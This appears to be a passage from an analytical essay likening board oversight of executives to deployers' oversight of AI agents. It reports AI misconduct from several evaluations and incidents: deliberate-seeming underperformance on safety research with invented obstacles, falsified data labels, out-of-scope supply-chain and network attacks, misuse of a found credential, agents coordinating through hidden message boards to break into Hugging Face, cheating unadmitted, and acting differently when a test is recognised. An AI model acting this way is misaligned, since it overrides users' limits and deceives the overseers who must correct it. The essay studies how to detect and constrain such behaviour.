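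These success rates are therefore most useful for comparing tools. They are not a reliable estimate of the chance that an audit of a commercial model would find its worst flaw. One advantage of blind audits over Dyck, Morse and Zingales's study of fraud is that researchers know how many flaws there are to find, although they also chose those flaws.

### Who gets to look

Most of this evidence concerns people who had access to the model's weights or full reasoning. A deployer that uses a model over the internet has neither by default. It sends text to the developer's servers and receives text back. The developer may return a summary of the chain of thought, or only the answer and any requests to use tools.

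AISI ran into this problem with Astra. According to OpenAI, the ordinary service didn't consistently give AISI summaries of the model's reasoning, and up to 80 percent were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring that relies on the summaries, including its own. It assessed some of Astra's raw reasoning, but only in single exchanges and in a limited time, and it couldn't finish testing how well Astra could be monitored as an agent. Customers with no special relationship with OpenAI probably can't expect to see more than AISI did.

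What each party can read depends on the product and the contract, but the usual position is roughly this:

| | Actions | Reasoning text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Whatever steps the product displays | Often a summary or nothing | None |
| Deployer using a model over the internet | Everything its own scaffold carries out | Whatever the developer's service returns, often a summary | None |
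| Deployer running downloaded weights | Everything its own scaffold carries out | All of it | All, if it has the staff to interpret them |
| Developer | Its own runs, and customers' runs as far as its service and privacy terms allow | All of it, for the same runs | All, for the same runs |
| Outside evaluator | The runs it conducts itself | What the developer agrees to show | Only if the developer grants access |

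The deployer in the second row is in a position close to that of an outside director. It reads a summary that the developer's system has prepared and can't compare it with the original. Unlike a director, the deployer has its own scaffold's log, but it may lose that if the developer also runs the scaffold.

A deployer can get more access by running a model with public weights on its own computers. J-lens readings for some of these models are already available online, and Young could read the reasoning of models that expose it. But the agent might be less capable, and the deployer would need people who can interpret what they find. Even AISI's specialists, who had the weights, accused three harmless models.

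The parties that can see the most inside an agent also tend to be the least independent. OpenAI monitors Astra's full chain of thought when it uses Astra internally, but it also sells Astra. A board that can't rely on executives to judge their own work can send in an auditor with a right to see the books. A deployer would need a similar right in its contract, such as the right to see the full reasoning text of any run that led to a loss, or to have an outside evaluator examine the model's activations on that run. Without such a right, a deployer may have the same problem that Duchin and colleagues found with outside directors, whose independence does little good when information is hard to get.

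## Whether copies and reruns predict what an agent will do

Directors can't rerun a chief executive's decision, but a deployer that has saved the text its agent received can give the same model the same decision a thousand times. This doesn't require the model's weights or its full reasoning, so even deployers with the least access to the model can do it. It's less clear whether an agent that behaves well in a thousand reruns will also behave well in actual use.

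### Changing only the supplier

Changing one fact at a time, as Kleinberg and colleagues proposed, takes some care with an agent. Suppose a company's purchasing agent approves Northgate, a well-known packaging firm, and a manager wonders whether it would have approved an unknown firm with the same offer. She could run a counterfactual test like this:

1. She decides in advance which outcome counts, here whether the agent approves the supplier. If she compares forty outcomes afterwards, one or two will probably differ by chance.
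2. She takes the text the agent received just before the decision and replaces Northgate's name everywhere, including the letterhead, the email addresses and the name on the bank account. If one old email still mentions Northgate, the agent may refuse because the documents don't match.
3. She uses several invented names. The model may have learned something about a real firm in training, such as a lawsuit, and then she would be changing more than the name.
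4. She adds a control in which one invented name replaces another. If that changes the approval rate just as much, the agent is reacting to something other than Northgate's reputation.
5. She runs each version many times, resetting a copy of the purchasing system before every run, and counts the approvals.

Say the agent approves Northgate in 88 percent of 400 runs and the unknown firm in 79 percent of another 400. The standard error of the difference is:

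√(0.88 × 0.12 / 400 + 0.79 × 0.21 / 400) ≈ 0.026

The 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the nine-point difference, from 4 to 14 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 runs of each version, the interval would run from about −5 to 23 points, and the manager couldn't tell whether the name mattered.

These runs cover only one purchase. To learn whether the agent favours famous suppliers in general, she should take 400 past purchases and run each of them once with each name. She also has to decide whether the preference is wrong, since a firm's reputation can be a sensible reason to trust it.

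OpenAI ran a similar test after its researchers noticed GPT-6 Astra doing strangely poor work on safety research. Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. The researchers gave Astra matched coding tasks with different framings. It completed about 16 percent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task appeared to be research on AI capabilities, and about 10 percent when it appeared to be safety research. Inspecting the original sessions had mostly failed to reveal this. In most of them, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's account in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

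The test shows that the framing mattered, but not why. Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that Astra underperformed strategically. He suggests that it may treat such tasks as suspicious without refusing them outright. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits his explanation fairly well but doesn't rule out others.

Overseers can test their own safeguards in the same way. OpenAI put its models in simulated workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and ran the tests with and without a policy that told the model when to get the user's approval. These are the shares of runs that went wrong:

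| | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, any misaligned outcome | 18.8 percent | 8.0 percent |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, unauthorised transactions | 38.0 percent | 7.4 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, any misaligned outcome | 3.4 percent | 3.0 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra, unauthorised transactions | 6.8 percent | 4.3 percent |

The policy made a large difference to Sol and a small one to Astra. A board that introduces a new approval rule can't rerun the same year without it, so it rarely sees the rule's effect this clearly. But OpenAI designed these tests to cause mistakes, so the 4.3 percent figure is not a forecast of how often a purchasing agent will make unauthorised payments.

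### How much a clean record is worth

Suppose the manager next wants to know how often the agent will pay the wrong account. She gives it 3,000 test bills and it makes no wrong payments. Its failure rate could still be above zero. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

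(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 runs without a wrong payment, the manager can put an upper bound of 0.1 percent on the failure rate, which is about 1,000 wrong payments in a million. The true rate may be much lower, but the manager would need about three million clean runs to bound it at one in a million.

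Small tests easily miss rare failures. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, according to OpenAI. Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84 percent chance of seeing no false labels. In another version of Apollo's test, the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, and Astra produced no false labels in 20,000 runs. That puts an upper bound of about 0.015 percent on the rate, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation.

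The formula also assumes that somebody would notice a failure. If the manager's checks catch only half of the wrong payments, her 3,000 clean runs count as only 1,500, and the bound doubles to 0.2 percent. Missed failures could be a serious problem when agents cheat. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it had tested for cheating had tried to cheat, by exploiting the task or its environment instead of solving the problem. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, and often didn't reason about it in their chain of thought.

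The runs must be independent too. Suppose the manager wrote only 30 test bills and ran each of them 100 times. Reruns of one bill tend to turn out alike, because the agent either understands that bill or doesn't. Statisticians have a rough correction for this, in which m is the number of runs per bill and ρ, between 0 and 1, is how alike those runs are:

runs that count = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, her 3,000 runs count as about 59, and the bound rises from 0.1 percent to about 5 percent. If ρ is 1, they count as 30, and the bound is about 10 percent. So repeating one case is a good way to find out why an agent did something, but a poor way to estimate how often it will fail. To estimate the failure rate, the manager needs many different bills, in roughly the proportions in which they will arrive.

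### The same model in two situations

OpenAI got closer to this by drawing its test cases from real work. It took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and kept each conversation fixed up to the last turn. It had Astra and Sol each produce that turn, while another model simulated their tools' responses. A monitor rated the results for severity. A rating of 3 meant behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

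Astra received 34 flags at that level or higher, or 0.063 percent of tasks, and Sol received 73, or 0.135 percent. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret key in a running service's settings and used it to read the company's Slack messages as that service.

The difference between 34 and 73 is unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI judged misalignment from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought is less informative than Sol's. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore be due to misbehaviour that the monitor couldn't detect. Astra also received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

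AISI put a pre-release version of Astra in a much more tempting situation to test whether it would go beyond its assignment and launch a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people's systems rely on. It gave the model hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of every tool, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI had also switched off the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks.

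Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Sol did so in 6.3 percent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. However, GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. AISI published the results on 28 September 2026, more than three weeks after the model's release.

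The wording of the instructions made a large difference. OpenAI's system card, which came out before AISI's post, reports out-of-scope attack behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed. When AISI ruled out internet access more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500 (0.4 percent), with an upper bound of about 1.3 percent (for two failures, the 3 in 3/n becomes 6.3). The 12 percent figure probably comes from a different set of runs, or a different way of counting, than the 29.2 percent. Deployers should say what is out of bounds, although even explicit instructions didn't stop every attack.

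Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. But asking protects nobody if no one is there to refuse, and Astra got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

An agent has no single failure rate. The 29.2 percent in AISI's test is more than 400 times the 0.063 percent in OpenAI's simulation, although the ratio isn't meaningful in itself because the two tests counted different kinds of misbehaviour. A chief executive who is honest in ordinary years might also behave differently in a crisis, and a board may see only one crisis in a decade. An overseer of AI agents can simulate a crisis hundreds of times in a week, but someone has to think of the right crisis to simulate.

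AISI drew on earlier incidents when it designed its test, and so did OpenAI. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a cybersecurity evaluation and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then wrote a test with a similar temptation. Sol mounted a substantial attack on an off-limits system in 55.4 percent of runs, and Astra did so in none. Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate the incident, cautioned readers against taking much comfort from this. Transformer quotes him as not finding it encouraging when specific misbehaviours fall from a high rate to about zero.

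One reason to share his doubt is that training may fix the failures people know about and leave others in place. OpenAI says it didn't build training exercises to target this test, although its training penalises cheating in general. It also acknowledges that a zero rate on this test is only limited evidence about other tasks. AISI's results support that caution, because the same model that had a zero rate in OpenAI's test attacked out-of-scope targets in AISI's.

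### When the agent recognises the test

The 3/n bound applies to the agent's real work only if the agent treats the test like real work. Suppose it recognises a share, a, of the runs as tests and is careful only in those. They reveal nothing about how it behaves when it thinks the work is real, and the bound becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × (1 − a))

For 3,000 clean runs, the results are:

| Runs recognised as tests | Runs that count | Upper bound on failure rate | Possible failures in a million tasks |
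|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 50 percent | 1,500 | 0.2 percent | 2,000 |
| 90 percent | 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 99 percent | 30 | about 10 percent | about 100,000 |

Measured rates of evaluation awareness are now high enough for this to matter. In 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated in about 13 percent of cases that it thought it was being tested, much more often than earlier models did, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. In Apollo's 2026 tests, Astra's rate was 41.1 percent at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5, and 50.6 percent at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. That caution probably also applies to the false labels Apollo found in 17 of 10,000 runs.

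More realistic tests arouse less suspicion. In OpenAI's simulation of real Codex tasks, Astra's output showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of runs and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test system built by AISI whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. The result dates from April, before Astra, so the newest models might be able to tell the difference.

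All these rates depend on what the model writes. Astra often writes little, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so the share of tests that Astra recognises could be well above 50.6 percent. OpenAI tried to remove the effect of test awareness by looking only at Codex tasks where neither model showed signs of it, and Astra still received about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but this filter can't exclude runs in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it.

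The formula describes the worst case, an agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test, and real agents seem less extreme. Suppressing Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test made it misbehave more in some cases, but left it at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model think more about its ethical principles. An overseer would face the same statistical problem if the model were trying to deceive.

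Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted inaccuracies in it. If it attacked only because it knew nothing was real, the 29.2 percent figure overstates the danger. But AISI notes that in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions. Behaving well towards things it believes are real doesn't make an agent safe if it might mistake a customer's network for a test.

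Executives also know when the auditors are coming, but a board can still learn from the company's ordinary results between audits. A deployer can do the same with an agent's logs. Logs have an advantage over tests because any failure in them happened in the conditions the deployer cares about, but by then the failure has already harmed someone.

### New versions of the agent

On 28 September 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

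GPT-6.1 was also less likely than its predecessor to stop before finishing a difficult task, a fault that OpenAI calls "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain finds it hard to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles with the need for it to stay within its permitted scope. Executives pose a similar problem, because the drive that makes someone good at closing deals can also make them impatient with the legal department.

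This is the best recent example of reruns providing evidence that a board can't get. Directors who appoint a chief executive have her references and her record at other companies, but they can't watch her do the job hundreds of times before they decide. OpenAI could do the equivalent with its model, and it held back a commercial product because of the results. The test scores and the threshold that the model failed to meet aren't public, so outsiders can't judge how close the decision was. The decision also doesn't show that the models OpenAI does release are safe. The company had planned the release expecting the model to pass, and it now intends to investigate why the behaviour got worse.

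GPT-6.1's results also show why a deployer can't carry an agent's record over to the next version. GPT-6 had respected limits better than Sol, but the improvement did not continue in GPT-6.1. A new version can also develop faults that its predecessor never had, such as the poor work on safety research that appeared in Astra but not in Sol. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's later findings on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI did release. The new model performed much like GPT-6 on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

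After an update, the manager with 3,000 clean runs should start counting again. She can still give the new version her old test bills and compare the results, as OpenAI did with Astra and Sol. But if developers have since trained on similar bills, or the new model recognises more of them as tests, an equally good score is weaker evidence than before.

Rerunning the tests can be expensive, though it may be cheap for invoices. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur reports that AISI put the median cost of a successful run in one simulated attack on a company network at $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars.

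### Tests that reach the outside world

An overseer can rerun the model, but not the people and systems it deals with. The purchasing agent might email a supplier, who might reply with a discount, a complaint or nothing. In a test, someone has to invent that reply, and the agent's next step depends on it. OpenAI checked the realism of its Codex simulation by asking a model to pick the real transcript out of a pair. The model wrongly picked the simulated Astra transcript 42.6 percent of the time, and a perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time. That is fairly good, but OpenAI simulated only the last turn of each conversation. In a long negotiation, small errors could build up until the test no longer resembled the job.

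The obvious remedy is to test the agent on real systems, but the test can then do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators thought they were running an exercise, and the three organisations had no part in it. According to Help Net Security, a misconfiguration had left another company's testing environment connected to the open internet.

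AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, while testing seven models over 122 runs to compare two simulated networks. This time the internet connection was deliberate. OpenAI says AISI enabled it so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to a human attacker's. The instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they couldn't, but didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

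AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 approached the maintainer of a real open-source project as part of a supply-chain attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm. In its technical paper, quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog, AISI says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

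These incidents leave evaluators with an awkward choice between sealed and open tests. In a sealed test, the agent may notice the missing internet or odd replies and behave differently. An open test relies on the agent behaving well, which is what evaluators are trying to find out. AISI's later simulation of Astra was a sensible compromise that used a realistic fake internet, though Astra still found some of the flaws.

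Keeping identifying information out of a test is also difficult. In April 2026, AISI ran the agent OpenClaw inside a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the organisation by name, worked out who was operating it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research. An agent that discovers it is inside a testing institute has strong evidence that it is being tested.

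Even a test that harms nobody may not be the test its designers intended. A mistake in AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, started both Astra models further inside the network, with more access to internal systems, than the researchers had intended. Both models completed it in every uninterrupted run. AISI noticed the error and published it with the results. An overseer who reads only a pass rate can't detect such mistakes, so a deployer should ask for the set-up and some transcripts as well as the score.

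### One flaw in every copy

Suppose a criminal sends a new kind of forged letter to 1,000 companies, each with its own accountant. Each accountant has a 1 percent chance of believing it, independently of the others. About ten companies will lose money, and it is almost impossible that all of them will. Now suppose the companies use copies of the same agent instead, and there is a 1 percent chance that the model has a flaw that makes it believe the letter every time. The expected number of companies that lose money is still ten, but most likely none will, and there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will.

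The second situation is much worse for a bank or an insurer that has to cover the losses. It is also better for the criminal, who can buy access to the same model and rerun it until he finds a letter that works. Companies can't protect themselves by adding more copies of the agent, and the letter might also get past a monitor built on the same model.

Copies don't always act alike, because the model chooses its words partly at random. In Zero Energy, all 11 of GPT-6 Astra's completed runs succeeded and so did all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's, while Sol never succeeded. In the supply-chain test, by contrast, Astra completed an attack in some runs but not in most. What the copies share in that case is a tendency, and the more copies a company runs, the more likely it is that one of them acts on it. If ten copies faced AISI's scenario independently, each with a 29.2 percent chance of completing the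 attack, the chance that at least one would do so is:

1 − (1 − 0.292)^10 ≈ 0.97

At Sol's failure rate of 6.3 percent, the chance that at least one of ten copies fails would be about 48 percent. A deployer that starts ten copies on the same job therefore needs a far lower failure rate per copy to keep the same overall risk as one that starts a single agent. If the copies can communicate, their failures may not be independent, and the true chance could be higher or lower.

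One advantage of shared flaws is that a discovery by one deployer can help the others. If a deployer finds that its agent believes the forged letter, every other deployer of that version can check for the same flaw right away, and the developer can try to train it out of every copy. A board that discovers its chief executive has been hiding losses, by contrast, learns almost nothing about the chief executives of other companies. But this advantage depends on the first deployer reporting what it found, and a company that has just lost money to a forgery may prefer to keep quiet.

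## Whether overseers can keep pace, alone or with AI monitors

A deployer can warn every other deployer about a flaw in its agent, but only after someone has found the flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI took nine days to realise it. OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and reported the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

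OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. The two reports give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages during training and reached the internet | An internal team at OpenAI noticed |
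| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's research network during a test | Responders to an alert found a message board, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service | Responders found that agents had administrator access, took the service offline and revoked their credentials |
| 7–8 July | Set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted its tests |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July |
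| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A new alert led OpenAI to its agents and then to Hugging Face, and it stopped the tests |

OpenAI's staff found a message board two weeks before the attack, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't know about the board, or didn't grasp its significance, when they dealt with the overloaded service in early July. This is close to the problem in *Caremark*, where the judge wanted important facts to reach people with the authority to act on them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. The right alert is easy to pick out afterwards, but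 OpenAI probably needed a rule about which alerts must go to someone senior more than extra people reading logs.

Overseers had little time to intervene once the attack began. At about 04:40 on 11 July, an agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server. By about 16:00, another could run its own commands there. A daily review would probably have come too late. Most of the agents stopped running early the next morning, for reasons METR couldn't determine, and OpenAI still didn't know about the attack.

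### How long the reading would take

At ten seconds an item, one person would need about 194 hours to read the agents' 70,000 messages and files. That is nearly two-thirds of the 300 hours a director spends on a company in a year. The agents wrote them in about 121 hours, so the reader would have fallen behind even reading around the clock. Ten seconds is optimistic, because many of the messages were long strings of capitals and abbreviations that METR found hard to interpret without context.

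METR reviewed about 1,300 full agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one. Reading them all would take 65,000 hours, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

OpenAI also could not rely on the other agents to report trouble, the way a board can sometimes rely on employees. At least one agent judged the attack malicious and refused to take part, but most of the agents using the message board at the time joined in.

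Faster reading wouldn't remove every delay. In another case that summer, an AI agent gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. The developer learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access and at least ten days after finding out.

### What careful review involves

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh describe people who had the time and knowledge to review agents properly. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. They divide oversight into steering (setting limits and giving guidance before a run), monitoring during the run, and auditing after it.

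In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those figures, but it used a single fly to represent the whole group. By luck, its answer fell within the permitted margin, and the team at first counted the run as a success. The lead researcher discovered that the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong" only by auditing the steps. A manager who checks only invoice totals could similarly miss that an agent guessed a tax rate and happened to be right that month.

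The same researcher monitored the agent by checking a few telling signs instead of trying to follow everything. When a fly walks, its left and right legs alternate, so two lines on a graph of their positions should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, the agent is probably analysing the wrong data. This check takes seconds but misses some errors. For example, Python counts from zero and the programming language MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame of the video and still produce a plausible graph.

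Steering the agent was also difficult, because the researchers had to either spell out the method in detail, which meant doing much of its thinking for it, or leave it to fill the gaps with its own assumptions. In one small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions, but detailed ones cost more to run.

This fieldwork shows what good review requires, but not how often reviewers miss errors. It also covers only one laboratory, whose team was testing agents and already knew how to do the work, so an ordinary deployer would probably find review harder. Passi and Singh mention a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. To check the two city names they produced, a reviewer would have to read 7,230 words of messages, which takes about half an hour.

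### Approval as a habit

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is hard to judge how well they review requests from this figure alone, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if one request in a thousand were dangerous.

To test human reviewers, Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

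The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. But they also knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful. The decline over a session looks like fatigue, but testers who click without reading reach their fiftieth request sooner, so they may account for more of the later requests. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most permission requests with an AI monitor. Even so, the testers caught only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands, and people working on their own code would have to catch several times that share to stop most of them.

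Users also tend to stop approving each step as they gain experience. A summary of an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring agent autonomy*, reports that automatic approval rose from about 20 percent of use among new users to over 40 percent among those with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, about 9 percent of the time compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. But the study itself, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that some may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. The interruption rate also doesn't show whether they stepped in at the right moments.

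People seem to take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes but only 3 percent of its individual requests. Users may reject a safe plan because they want something else, but they have evidently read it. A deployer could therefore have a person approve the agent's plan, then limit the agent's permissions to what the plan requires.

Software companies provide more evidence because they keep records of who reviewed what. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague can examine before it becomes part of the program. In June 2025, one company's chief technology officer told its programmers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024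 to April 2026. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month. By then, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, automated review covered more of them than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

Developers reverted changes, or fixed them after merging, at about the same rates as before. This is mildly reassuring about the quality of the code but weaker evidence about the quality of review, because people revert a change only if they notice a fault. For example, if 2 percent of changes are faulty and people notice half of the faults, they revert 1 percent of changes. If the share of faulty changes rises to 4 percent and people notice only a quarter of the faults, they still revert 1 percent, but three times as many faults remain. The company's own measure, the number of merged pull requests, is even weaker evidence, since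 a reviewer who approves everything will push it up. The company was also an unusually favourable case, because it had no limits on AI use and was keen to adopt it.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people as they reviewed more and more pull requests from AI agents. Over 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The median size of the agents' changes stayed the same, and approval of human programmers' work in the same projects declined. The study suggests that reviewers were approving out of habit, but they may also have learned which agents to trust, and approval rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

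Human programmers' work may be getting less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 percent for other changes. The share of other changes that received a formal human review stayed near 80 percent, so an organisation that counted only completed reviews would have missed most of the decline.

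### Limits that act before anyone notices

A company can also set limits that work whether or not a reviewer is paying attention. Knight Capital, an American trading firm, is the standard example of what happens without them. Knight had installed new trading software on only seven of its eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on the eighth kept sending orders for customer requests that had already been filled. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order, 212 customer orders led to over four million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

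Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. Before the market opened, its systems sent them 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error, but nobody acted on them. Once the losses began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse. The account filling up with unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but the system that tracked the account relied on people to watch it and couldn't stop new orders.

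The SEC had adopted a rule against this in 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to the market to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or look like mistakes. The controls that do this must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, without admitting or denying them. The rule didn't prevent the loss, because a broker can have a written limit without connecting it to the software that places orders.

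The same arithmetic applies to an agent that pays bills. Suppose a fault makes it send a wrong $500 payment every second. If a manager notices after 20 minutes, the company has paid out $600,000. If the payment software allows the agent only $50,000 a day, the payments stop after 100 seconds. The manager can then take an hour to find out what happened without the loss growing.

The cap still wouldn't stop a single forged bill for $48,000, and whether an email misleads a customer can't be measured with a simple number. A low cap also blocks legitimate work, which gives people a reason to raise it. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written rules letting some commands run without approval, according to Anthropic, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything.

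A capable agent can also search for a way around a limit and may find one, whereas Knight's software was merely broken. OpenAI thought it had cut its test agents off from the internet, but they reached it through a service the company had provided for installing software. OpenAI now plans to use several independent barriers, so that a fault in one doesn't open the others.

### Handing the reading to another AI system

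An AI monitor is an AI system that reviews another AI system's actions or reasoning and flags problems. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for using one. The monitor checks each action before Claude Code carries it out and blocks those that seem destructive or out of bounds. If it blocks too many, it goes back to asking the user. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent, and it did as well late in a session as early on.

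Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the monitor. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose which way to work, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks, and because a model graded the harm.

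BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside test of an earlier version of the monitor, which did much worse. The testers varied how risky a task was and how many things a mistaken action could affect. The monitor missed 115 of 142 actions (81 percent) that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked about 20 percent of the legitimate ones. Anthropic had reported a miss rate of 17 percent from a different set of cases. A monitor can evidently be good at spotting obviously destructive commands but bad at judging how much the user meant to permit, and deployers will often need that judgement more.

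False alarms also matter when the volume is high. Suppose agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitor catches 89 percent of the dangerous ones and flags 1 percent of the safe ones. It will raise about 1,009 flags. At ten seconds each, a person could check them in less than three hours, while checking every action would take about 278 hours. But only about nine flags are real, so she would dismiss more than 100 false alarms for each real one and may end up approving actions out of habit again.

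OpenAI uses a similar monitor in its products but didn't use it in the July tests. After the incident, the company ran the monitor on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. OpenAI calls the result preliminary. The company was testing its own monitor on transcripts it knew contained an attack, and the result doesn't show how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work. If the monitor could only raise an alert, somebody would still have had to stop the test, which the on-call staff decided not to do in June.

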